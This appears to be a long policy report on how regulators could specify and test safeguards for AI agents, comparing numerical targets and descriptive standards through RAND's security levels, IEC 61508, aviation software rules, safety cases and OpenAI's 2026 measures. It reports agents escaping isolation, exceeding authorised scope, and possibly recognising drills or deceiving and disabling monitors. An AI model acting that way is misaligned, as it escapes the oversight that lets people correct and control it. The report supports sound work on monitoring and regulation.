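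The companies also compared their models with different baselines. In May 2025 OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used whatever else was publicly available. Amazon's choice allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each new model adds 5% to the risk from everything already available, and every company considers that increase insignificant. After ten models the risk is 63% higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and no company has crossed its threshold. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase, but the Forum worries that a developer that uses one could fall behind less careful rivals.

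### How to write a usable capacity standard

Anthropic's version of the biological threshold was more specific than most. It covered people with a basic scientific or technical education but no specialised expertise, who have funding and up to a year. The assessor compares what they could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the internet of 2023. This description is detailed enough for a researcher to design an experiment from it, which is a fair test of whether a worded requirement is usable.

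A capacity standard needs the same kind of detail. It should describe the ability with a verb for something an assessor can watch people do, so "halt" is better than "manage". It should also state the conditions, because a team that can halt an agent during working hours may not be able to do so on a public holiday, or when ten thousand agents are running. The drafter also has to decide what the developer must withstand, which may be an accident, such as a crash of the monitor, or an opponent, such as an agent that disguises its actions.

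For biological risks, the Forum recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, because one result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Assessing whether staff can halt agents also requires more than one kind of evidence. A drill can show that staff are able to stop an agent when they half expect to, and the record of real incidents shows whether they do it when they aren't expecting to.

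Someone must judge this evidence and have the power to demand more. RAND studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and counts verification and enforcement among the four foundations of a working system, along with capable institutions and the security requirements.

Finally, a standard needs levels described in words, so that the assessor can do more than pass or fail the developer. Describing the weak level is especially useful. Nearly every developer can claim some version of an ability, but a developer will find it much harder to present a weak version as adequate when the regulator has already described that version as weak.

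The running example could look like this at three levels. The wording is invented.

| | Weak | Adequate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | Staff can stop an agent once somebody reports that it has left its scope. | The developer detects an out-of-scope action, halts the agent before serious damage follows, and establishes what it did and why. | As for adequate, and the developer also finds and halts any other agent that took part. |
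| **Conditions** | Office hours; agents that customers use. | Any hour; all agents, including those the developer uses internally. | As for adequate, and also while the main monitor is out of action. |
| **What it must withstand** | An agent that strays by mistake. | An agent that looks for ways round its restrictions in order to finish a task. | Several agents that cooperate, know how the monitor works and try to deceive or disable it. |
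| **Evidence** | A written procedure and a drill that the developer designed. | Unannounced drills that the assessor designed, and the records of all real incidents. | As for adequate, and a sustained attempt by an outside team, with access to the monitor's design, to get agents past it. |
| **Assessor** | The developer's own safety team. | An independent assessor with access to logs and staff. | An independent assessor whom the regulator appoints, with the same access. |

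A regulator could require the adequate level for agents that handle customers' files and the strong level for agents that can change the developer's own security software. The lowest entry in a column should decide the grade. Otherwise a developer with nobody on duty at night could still raise its grade with an excellent report from its outside testers.

This is still far from precise. "Serious damage" needs a definition, and two assessors could read the same log and disagree about whether the agent was looking for a way around its restrictions or had made a mistake. If a developer cannot reach the strong level by any method it knows, it should not give its agents that kind of access.

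### RAND's security levels

The most developed capacity standard for AI concerns the theft of model weights. A thief can run the stolen model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND defines five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably keep out.

| Level | What the system can likely thwart | Who the attackers are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
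| 2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals, and capable groups that are not trying very hard |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
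| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

To work out what each level requires, RAND listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover. Experts rated how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND then generally assigned the defence against a method to the lowest level where its feasibility for the corresponding attackers was rated above 1. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company needs the defences specific to those methods only at level 4 or 5. RAND revised the lists with the experts over several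 rounds.

The resulting measures are concrete, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it. At level 2, a company logs every sensitive interaction with the weights and always has qualified security staff available. At level 3, it also runs a programme against insider threats, lets authorised users reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder, and hires an elite outside team, with access to the design and code, to attack its systems. At level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the company stores the weights.

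Naming the attacker makes a company's claim much easier to prove wrong. If a disgruntled employee steals the weights, the theft casts serious doubt on "we are at level 3", whereas no event could refute "we take security seriously". The levels also show which threats a company does not claim to have planned for. A company at level 2, for example, has not planned for insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND introduced fixed levels partly because companies that define their own security needs can reach very different conclusions about what is enough.

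The words "likely" and "most" leave much to the assessor's judgment. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a level 4 system defeats 95% of standard operations by a foreign intelligence agency, which counts as most of them. If the agency makes ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A company could therefore fit the description of level 4 and still have a substantial chance of losing its weights.

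The experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about the two strongest classes. An assessor would therefore have the least evidence to rely on at the levels meant for the strongest attackers.

It is also unclear whether a company reaches a level by carrying out the listed measures or by being able to stop the attacker. A company could adopt every measure at level 3 and still lose its weights to a criminal gang if it carried out one badly or the gang found a new method. RAND doesn't claim that the measures are sufficient. It calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform security teams' decisions without overriding them.

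Others have built on the scheme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt at a standard for the top level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies five similar levels to research ideas, which are harder to protect because an employee can give one away in a brief conversation.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

RAND's levels describe a single ability, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI graded a whole organisation in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). He wrote the document in 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would look like. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks. MIRI published the draft five years later with few changes.

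Yudkowsky describes each dimension at three levels, "token", "improving" and "adequate", and adds an "excellent" level for some. The table paraphrases two of these levels. To "align" an AI here means to make it reliably do what is good for people.

| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy command** | The people in control are not opposed to the very idea of aligning AGI. | Everyone in command, including the board, understands the danger. The board would accept technical leaders' having a way to erase the disks ready. |
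| **Research closure** | Staff can keep a discovery secret, at some personal cost. | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and information stays with those who need it. |
| **Operational security** | Random people cannot wander through the building. | Major governments cannot steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort. Staff pass screening like that for a government security clearance. |
| **Common good commitment** | Leaders do not openly praise dictatorship, and they say vague things about sharing the benefits. | Leaders commit themselves to a specific kind of long-run goal for humanity, and put not destroying humanity first. |
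| **Alignment mindset** | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI will not automatically do what they want. | Someone who has proved able to invent deep new alignment measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited influence. |
| **Resources** | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract more. | The project is two years ahead of everyone else. |

The security dimension is the easiest to use. At the improving level, between the two in the table, "your little brother" can't steal the work. A reader with no training can tell that apart from keeping out a major government, and can probably guess which of the two a given company has achieved. Yudkowsky expected that, for at least a year, a project would have an AI that it could not yet use safely, but that a thief could use to cause a catastrophe by removing its safeguards. He derives the secrecy required at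 the adequate level from that scenario, much as a numerical target can be derived from a tolerated risk. If a project with adequate secrecy merges with one at the improving level, he rates the combined project as only improving.

No regulator, however, could enforce a standard for the alignment mindset as Yudkowsky described it. He thought that people with only ordinary caution may be unable to recognise deeper understanding in others, and most regulators would be in that group. He wrote that a new project could essentially get this mindset only by trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, although he would not rule out a project led by another researcher, Paul Christiano. He thought this dimension was so difficult because there are no clear instructions for improving on it that work regardless of who follows them.

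Yet the same passage contains perhaps the strongest argument for requiring capacities. Yudkowsky doubted that even a brilliant programmer could succeed at alignment by following someone else's written scheme. He expected that some of its ideas would be wrong and others missing, and that somebody would have to notice before a disaster and think of new ones. If he is right, no list of tests is enough, and a developer needs people who can recognise when the list has failed. But this is also the kind of ability that an outsider would find hardest to grade.

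Two other dimensions would not work as requirements for an industry. Only one project can be two years ahead of everyone else, so at most one developer could be adequate in resources. The long-run goal Yudkowsky had in mind is his own proposal, roughly that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Many reasonable developers would not endorse it. These limits reflect the document's purpose more than a fault in it, because he was describing a project that a worried researcher could join in good conscience.

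### Whether regulating management changes results

Both schemes rest mainly on expert judgement. The best evidence that requirements of this general kind change what companies do comes from older management-based regulation.

In the 1990s, fourteen American states adopted laws on toxic chemicals that required plants to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The laws did not prescribe a method or a result. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes over time at plants under these laws with changes at other plants. Total pounds of toxic releases fell by more at plants under the laws, and those plants were also more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at the source.

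This is good evidence by the standards of the field, where many studies look at one industry or a few dozen firms. And because Bennear compared changes, a state whose plants had always been dirtier than average would not distort the result for that reason alone. But states chose whether to pass these laws, and local pressure may already have been pushing plants to clean up in the states that did. Counting total pounds also treats mild and deadly chemicals the same.

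The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar state programmes, found that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. Any fall in reported pollution could therefore be partly due to a change in reporting.

Reviews of the wider evidence are lukewarm. *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, a later article by Bennear and a co-author, concludes that many flexible approaches can sometimes work, to some degree, and that results vary. Even Coglianese and Nash, who want regulators to consider regulating management more seriously, discuss four empirical studies and find that it can improve environmental performance, but probably not enough or reliably enough to become the main way of protecting the environment.

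The evidence applies only indirectly to capacity standards, because the chemical laws required firms only to plan. Unannounced drills might well have more effect than a requirement to plan, since a firm can write a good plan and never use it, but Bennear's study cannot show whether they would.

A chemical plant releases something measurable in an ordinary year, but catastrophes are rare, and the National Academies warn that rules meant to prevent them are inherently difficult to assess. A regulator could enforce a capacity standard for AI agents for ten years, see no catastrophe, and still not know whether the standard had helped prevent one.

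Near misses can provide some evidence of whether a standard is working. The National Academies suggest that regulators and firms work together to track them, even though they may be too weakly related to major accidents to serve as enforceable targets. For AI agents, a regulator could collect reports of every out-of-scope action that staff discovered late or by luck, and see whether such reports become rarer after the standard takes effect. The regulator would also have to check that developers had not simply stopped looking for these actions.

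## The case for using both

An assessor can time how long an agent keeps working after someone orders it to stop, and can repeat the test a thousand times to get a figure that a second assessor would confirm. She has no comparable way to measure whether a monitor would notice a trick that nobody has thought of. Supporters of a mixed requirement conclude that a regulator should set a numerical target where it can count failures and describe the required ability where it can't. The regulator would replace more of the descriptions with numbers as measurement improves.

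Engineers who design safety equipment have worked with a mixture like this since the 1990s.

### How IEC 61508 separates hardware from design

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people from machinery and industrial plant, such as the sensor, controller and valve that shut off the gas when the pressure in a pipe rises too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest, and a risk assessment of the plant determines which level such a system needs. Lundteigen and Rausand give the range allowed for random hardware failures at each level in *Concepts and Requirements*.

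| Level | Average chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

The middle column applies to equipment that is idle most of the time, like the gas valve, and the right-hand column to equipment that works all the time. Critical functions in railway signalling often have to reach level 4.

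Suppose a valve jams about once in a million hours, and nobody notices until the yearly test. A jam then lasts half a year on average, so the chance that the valve is jammed when the plant needs it is about 10^-6 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044, which is within the band for level 2. Monthly tests would reduce that chance to about 0.0004, which is within the band for level 3.

This calculation works because valves wear out at random times, at a rate that a manufacturer can learn from thousands of identical valves. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, uses the term "systematic faults" for a different kind of problem, including errors of specification or design that make a system fail under a particular combination of inputs. If the controller's software misreads one unusual pressure signal, it will misread that signal every time, in every plant that uses it. A spare controller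 with the same software will fail at the same moment. The system will have a perfect record until that signal arrives, and running it long enough to be confident that no such fault exists would be impractical.

IEC 61508 addresses these faults through "systematic capability", a grade for the quality of a component's design. An assessor looks at how the manufacturer controlled quality, managed the work, analysed possible failures and checked the design. Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) puts a technique for calculating hardware failure probabilities in one annex and worked examples of the tables for software in another.

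ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, explains in a brochure that a system reaches a safety integrity level only if it meets the failure target, the rules on redundancy and the required systematic capability, which is a grade for design. The component with the lowest grade limits the whole system. There is good reason to judge failure rates and design separately. If engineers guessed a failure rate for the software and added it to the measured rate for the valve, the total would look precise, and an excellent valve could make up for careless programming. Aviation regulators similarly judge airborne software by how its makers developed it.

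The monitor is often itself an AI model, and every copy of it has the same blind spots, so its 99% should not be treated like a reliability figure for hardware. A disguised command that gets past it once will probably get past every copy until somebody retrains it. The mechanism that stops an agent is more like the gas valve, because servers crash and networks lose messages at rates that engineers can count, although its software can have design faults too. In the running example, then, a number suits "halt" better than "detect", and "investigate" least of all.

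### Starting with principles and adding rules

*From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 handbook chapter, recommends high-level principles for now but expects regulation to become more rule-based as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. It considers how specific the requirements for nine safety practices could be. Rules on reporting ordinary software flaws could already be fairly specific, since established programmes offer norms to copy. Requirements to monitor and prevent misuse, which might include being ready to withdraw a model quickly, should stay quite abstract because the best techniques will change. The chapter would still let standards bodies set objectives for preventing misuse, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions).

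Regulation doesn't have to move in this direction. In American nuclear regulation, in-house experts first wrote concrete rules, and the regulator later made them more principle-based. The chapter's recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and two years later some have held up better than others.

The assumptions that risks are poorly understood and that safety practices are immature look sound. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, reported in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerged earlier, while developers were still building a model. In July, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argued in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that no mature system existed for monitoring agents in the numbers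 that companies were deploying. They cite an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. OpenAI's recent work shows that methods for stopping an agent have advanced further than methods for detecting when one needs to be stopped.

The chapter also assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but lack the incentive to do enough. Both assumptions still seem right. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* recounts that in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security test got around their isolation from the internet and accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built new safeguards deep inside its own infrastructure, where an outsider could hardly have built them. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after another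 escape in September, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's own account. So a developer will sometimes make a large sacrifice for safety, but here it did so after its agents had escaped. The halt also supports the assumption that the biggest developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, since a company able to stop this work for 11 days could probably handle a vague rule.

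The remaining two assumptions, which concern regulators, are weaker. One is that regulators have little expertise or information. This is less true of the British government than it was, because AISI has three years' experience of testing frontier models. However, AISI says it is not seeking to mandate requirements, but hopes best practice could later inform formal standards. The other assumption is that regulators can judge a developer's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. That is plausible for practices they can see, but less so when the danger is something the developer left out. For instance, the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft missed the hazard behind a fatal fire.

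On balance, the assumptions still support writing most of a safety requirement as description. They just as strongly support close oversight, which according to the chapter includes investigative powers and possibly regulators based permanently in developers' offices.

### How a safety case uses numbers

One tool the chapter suggests for this oversight is a safety case, like those Britain requires for offshore platforms. The developer would submit it before deploying a new system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the view that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, specify that a safety case covers deployment in a given context. This matters because an argument that an agent is safe in a sealed test network does little to show that the same agent is safe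 with access to customers' email.

A safety case has a main claim at the top, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each smaller claim. For the running example, with invented figures, the main claim could be that agents which leave their scope in customers' file systems will not cause serious damage. It might rest on these claims:

- The monitor flags out-of-scope actions. In drills it flagged 497 out of 500.
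- The drills resemble real use. Outside testers based them on the past year's incidents and added attacks of their own.
- Agents don't behave differently in drills. Testers found no sign that agents recognised them.
- The developer can stop an agent in time. The slowest of 1,000 trial stops took 40 seconds, while the fastest serious damage in simulations took three minutes.

The result of 497 out of 500 is evidence only for the claim about flagging. If agents recognise drills and behave well in them, even a high score is almost worthless, but it would still pass if the only requirement were a numerical target. In a safety case, the developer has to state that the drills resemble real use, and a reviewer can challenge that statement. Numbers also improve the safety case. "We can stop agents quickly" is hard to dispute, but anyone can compare 40 seconds with three minutes and ask how the simulations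 produced the three-minute figure.

A safety case can't establish how much safety is enough, so the regulator still has to decide whether three misses in 500 are acceptable. A skilled writer can also make a weak argument look complete.

### OpenAI's safeguards in 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows how one developer has mixed the two forms. In August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had expanded its monitoring and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces whatever scores well.

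OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argue that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally in the form of a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability. This is the problem of systematic faults again, since last year's record is weak evidence about a new model that can fail in new ways. The Indian Express also points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

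Much of the proposal is about what staff must do. According to Bu Shuqing's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another staff member looks for weaknesses in each safety case and writes a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then judge the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

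The guidelines also call for "blocking thresholds" on how far a model recognises that it is being tested, presumably levels above which a run may not proceed. These could be very useful, because a model that recognises tests may behave well only in tests. But neither The Indian Express nor Bu reports a value for these thresholds or for the time limit after which an unanswered alert automatically pauses a run.

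In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to model output. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers must link every job involving agents to an approved safety case, and that Control Room denies all requests if it breaks down. Software can check whether a safety case was approved, but not whether it should have been. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. At each stage the company asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. This is a capacity standard, about as loose as the "sufficiently minimize" test in the company's older *Preparedness Framework*.

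The table shows which of these criteria are public and numerical.

| What the criterion covers | What OpenAI has made public |
|---|---|
| Time from detecting a concern to issuing an alert | 30 minutes, as an aim |
| Time for staff to rule out a false alarm on a highest-priority alert | 30 minutes, after which they are expected to pause the activity |
| Time from an order to stop a research job to the end of its output | At most 35 seconds, by the company's own account |
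| Share of misaligned actions the monitor must catch | "High recall", with no figure reported |
| How far a model may recognise tests | Blocking thresholds, with no values reported |
| Safety needed for a model to advance or be released | A description |

The public numbers all measure how quickly OpenAI reacts to a problem it has noticed. How often it notices problems matters more, and there are no public numbers for that. When OpenAI tested a new monitoring system in July by replaying cases in which a model had misbehaved, it reported that the system caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and that the ones it missed were of low severity, which isn't enough to calculate a miss rate. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the 35-second figure, or data on how often Control Room has stopped a job.

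OpenAI's published times let outsiders check its performance. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives the timing of the September escape. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, meeting the 30-minute target, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. If this was a highest-priority alert, OpenAI missed its deadline for pausing by about two hours. A promise to respond "promptly" would have made it harder to establish that the company was late. The incident also shows that the 35-second limit covers little by itself, because it starts only when an order to stop reaches Control Room.

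OpenAI's decision to delay a model this autumn appears to have depended on judgement. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back and said it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The delay is evidence that companies do not use discretion only to excuse themselves, since a descriptive standard was enough to hold back a flagship product. But outsiders cannot tell how often the model exceeded its scope, or how much it would have to improve before release. If OpenAI releases it next spring, they will not know whether the model improved or the company decided to stop waiting.

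OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which developers must show that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from December, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the company did not set the exact threshold.

### The running example in combined form

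A regulator could combine the two sentences of the running example as follows. All the figures are invented.

**The developer must meet these numbers:**

- After an order to stop, an agent produces no further output within 60 seconds, in at least 999 of 1,000 unannounced trials.
- If nobody has dismissed a serious alert within 15 minutes, the agent stops automatically, in at least 99 of 100 trials.
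- The monitor flags at least 99% of out-of-scope actions in drills that the assessor designs and renews every six months.

**The developer must also show an independent assessor that it can:**

- detect and halt out-of-scope actions of kinds that the drills did not include, by an agent that is looking for ways round its restrictions;
- establish afterwards what the agent did and why.

The developer submits a safety case that explains why the drill results should hold in real use. The developer complies only if it meets every part of the requirement.

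The requirement keeps the 99% target as a minimum, despite the monitor's blind spots. A monitor that misses familiar tricks is clearly inadequate, but catching them all doesn't prove that it is good enough, so the requirement also describes what the monitor must be able to do.

The regulator would review the boundary between numerical targets and descriptive standards every year. Investigation, for example, could move from a descriptive standard to a numerical target. Testers could stage incidents, keep a secret record of what happened, and compare it with the account the developer's staff put together from the logs. If different assessors kept getting similar results, the regulator could require a correct account within 48 hours in nine out of ten staged incidents. The boundary can also move the other way. If agents began to recognise the drills, the regulator should stop relying on the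 99% target until somebody had designed better drills.

### Whether the number crowds out the rest

Critics of a mixed rule can object that developers and assessors will in practice focus on the numbers and neglect the description. Suppose a developer has time for only one repair before its assessment. Its agents take 70 seconds to stop, which is over the limit, and its investigators can't make sense of the newest agents' logs. An assessor will certainly fail the developer for the stopping time. If there is only a one in five chance that she would also fail it for the investigators' problem, the developer should fix the stopping time, which gives it an 80% chance of passing. Fixing the investigators' problem instead would guarantee failure, even if that problem matters far more for safety. The assessor also has reason to focus on the stopping time, because a company's lawyers will find a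 measurement much harder to challenge than her judgment of the investigators.

The best reply draws on IEC 61508, which requires a system to meet all of its conditions. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by making its valves ten times better than the level requires while its design work falls short. Likewise, under the combined rule, a developer that cuts its stopping time from 50 seconds to five gets no credit towards the requirement for investigators. Developers would have a much stronger incentive to focus on the numerical target if the regulator added up points for each part and set a pass mark for the total.

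But this reply works only if assessors do fail developers on the descriptive part. If the chance of failing on the investigators were four in five, a developer that fixed only the stopping time would probably still fail, so it would have to pay for both. A brochure that explains how IEC 61508 combines its conditions is not evidence of how strictly anyone applies them.

A regulator could improve the odds by having separate assessors judge the described abilities before they see any scores. It could also publish how many developers fail each part. If developers failed only the numerical targets for several years, the regulator would have to find out whether they were really meeting the descriptive standards or whether its assessors had stopped checking them properly. The American nuclear regulator already combines numerical indicators with inspections, so neither change would require a new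 kind of institution.

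## Can testing show that a numerical target is met?

Suppose an assessor stages 100 forbidden actions and the monitor flags every one. This isn't enough to show that the monitor meets the 99% target, because a monitor that catches only 97% would also pass all 100 drills about one time in 20. The assessor needs more drills, and a short calculation gives the number. Most people on both sides would accept that calculation, but they disagree about whether tests of an AI system meet the conditions under which it holds, and about what a regulator should do when a target is too strict for anyone to test.

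### How many drills a target needs

Let p be the highest miss rate that the target allows, so p is 0.01 for a target of 99%. A monitor that misses at exactly that rate gets through one drill with probability 1 − p, and through n independent drills with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor wants a flawless run to be unlikely for a monitor that bad or worse. By convention "unlikely" usually means at most 5%, which statisticians call 95% confidence. She therefore needs

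(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p.

| Share of actions the monitor must catch | Highest miss rate | Drills needed, without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 99.8% | 1 in 500 | 1,497 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in a million | about 3 million |

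The 99.8% row corresponds to the safeguards against infrastructure attacks in the earlier example, which could fail in at most 0.2% of attempts.

The assessor can continue the test after a miss but then needs more drills in total, 473 with one miss or 773 with three. So the result of 497 out of 500, which earlier examples treated as meeting the 99% target, doesn't establish that the monitor catches 99%. A monitor that catches just under 99% would do at least that well about one time in four. With 95% confidence, the result supports only the claim that the catch rate is at least about 98.5%.

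The flawless-run test can also fail good monitors. A monitor that catches 99.5% of forbidden actions, which is above the target, would get through 299 drills without a miss only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a developer would need a monitor that misses about one forbidden action in 2,800.

A regulator can avoid this by comparing the score directly with the target, but then some systems below the target will pass. If the pass mark is 90% on 1,000 answers, the kind of pass rate that China sets for generative AI, a system that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time will score 890 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 10. It will reach 900 about one time in six. If its developer may retake the test with fresh questions, the system has roughly an even chance of passing within four attempts. A system with a true rate of 91% will fail about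 one time in eight. The regulator could raise the pass mark to 916, which a system just below 90% would reach only about 5% of the time, but the 91% system would then fail about three times in four.

The combined requirement in the previous section, that agents stop within 60 seconds in at least 999 of 1,000 trials, has the same weakness. A mechanism with a true failure rate of three in 1,000 would pass about one time in five.

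Tests are much better at showing that a developer has missed a target than that it has met one. If a monitor misses ten actions in 299 drills, the assessor can be fairly sure that it falls short of 99%, since a monitor that met the target would miss ten or more only about one time in a thousand.

### Why nobody can test software to one failure in a billion

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours made this a practical problem for software engineers decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a direct test would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take about 114,000 years on average with ten copies running at once, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

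Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by tracking how a program's reliability improves as they fix bugs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the obvious bugs early but hardly ever triggers the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

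Another idea was to have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. People tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli add that such experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable software but can never prove it for very reliable software, because the joint failures would take centuries to appear.

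Littlewood and Strigini asked what a flawless test entitles someone to believe. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and watches it run for T hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

T / (T + t).

A tester who starts with no particular reason to trust a piece of software, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, has an even chance of seeing another 1,000 such hours and a one-in-ten chance of seeing another 9,000. She could instead start with good reasons to trust the software. But to claim a typical life of a million hours after testing for a thousand, she would essentially have to believe the claim before the test began.

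The aviation target is a reasonable thing for the public to want, since it amounts to about a 10% chance of a single such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. But it is far stricter than anything a test can confirm before the aircraft enter service.

### What aviation requires instead

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular on aircraft systems, acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states it can be in, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a disciplined process for preventing and finding mistakes, which must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more damage.

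The main guide for aircraft software is DO-178C, whose drafting committee finished work in 2011. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, explain that it has five levels, based on the worst effect the software's misbehavior could have on the aircraft. They range from level A, with the most rigorous objectives, to level E, with none. Developers have to show, for example, that they track versions properly and that the software's requirements follow from those of the whole system. *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a guide from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 71 objectives, 43 of them about verification. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) quote DO-178C's warning that meeting a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

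The best-known numerical target in safety engineering does not translate into a measured failure rate for software. This counts against citing aviation as proof that regulators can verify very strict targets for AI by testing, but it doesn't prove that the alternative works. Littlewood and Strigini complained of an earlier version of DO-178C that certifiers required a very low failure probability, found that nobody could demonstrate it, and accepted a method that didn't demonstrate it either. A good record is also weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of its past projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success on the eleventh at 11/12. When Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C, they found it hard to discern why meeting the objectives justifies the conclusion.

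Engineers still disagree about what testing can show. IEC 61508, the industrial standard discussed in the previous section, includes an optional method for assigning existing software a safety level based on its record of past use. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the figures, which follow the 3/p rule. At 95% confidence, level 2 requires 3,000 failure-free uses and level 4 requires 300,000. They think the method is unsound because it treats each use of a program as independent of the others, like a coin toss. A program with a counter that overflows can work 65,535 times in a row and fail on the next run. One that mishandles 29 February could have started in March 2016 and run perfectly for four years before it failed. An AI agent that works for weeks and keeps notes for itself is also affected by its earlier work, so a thousand one-hour drills are weak evidence of how it will behave in its thousandth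 hour.

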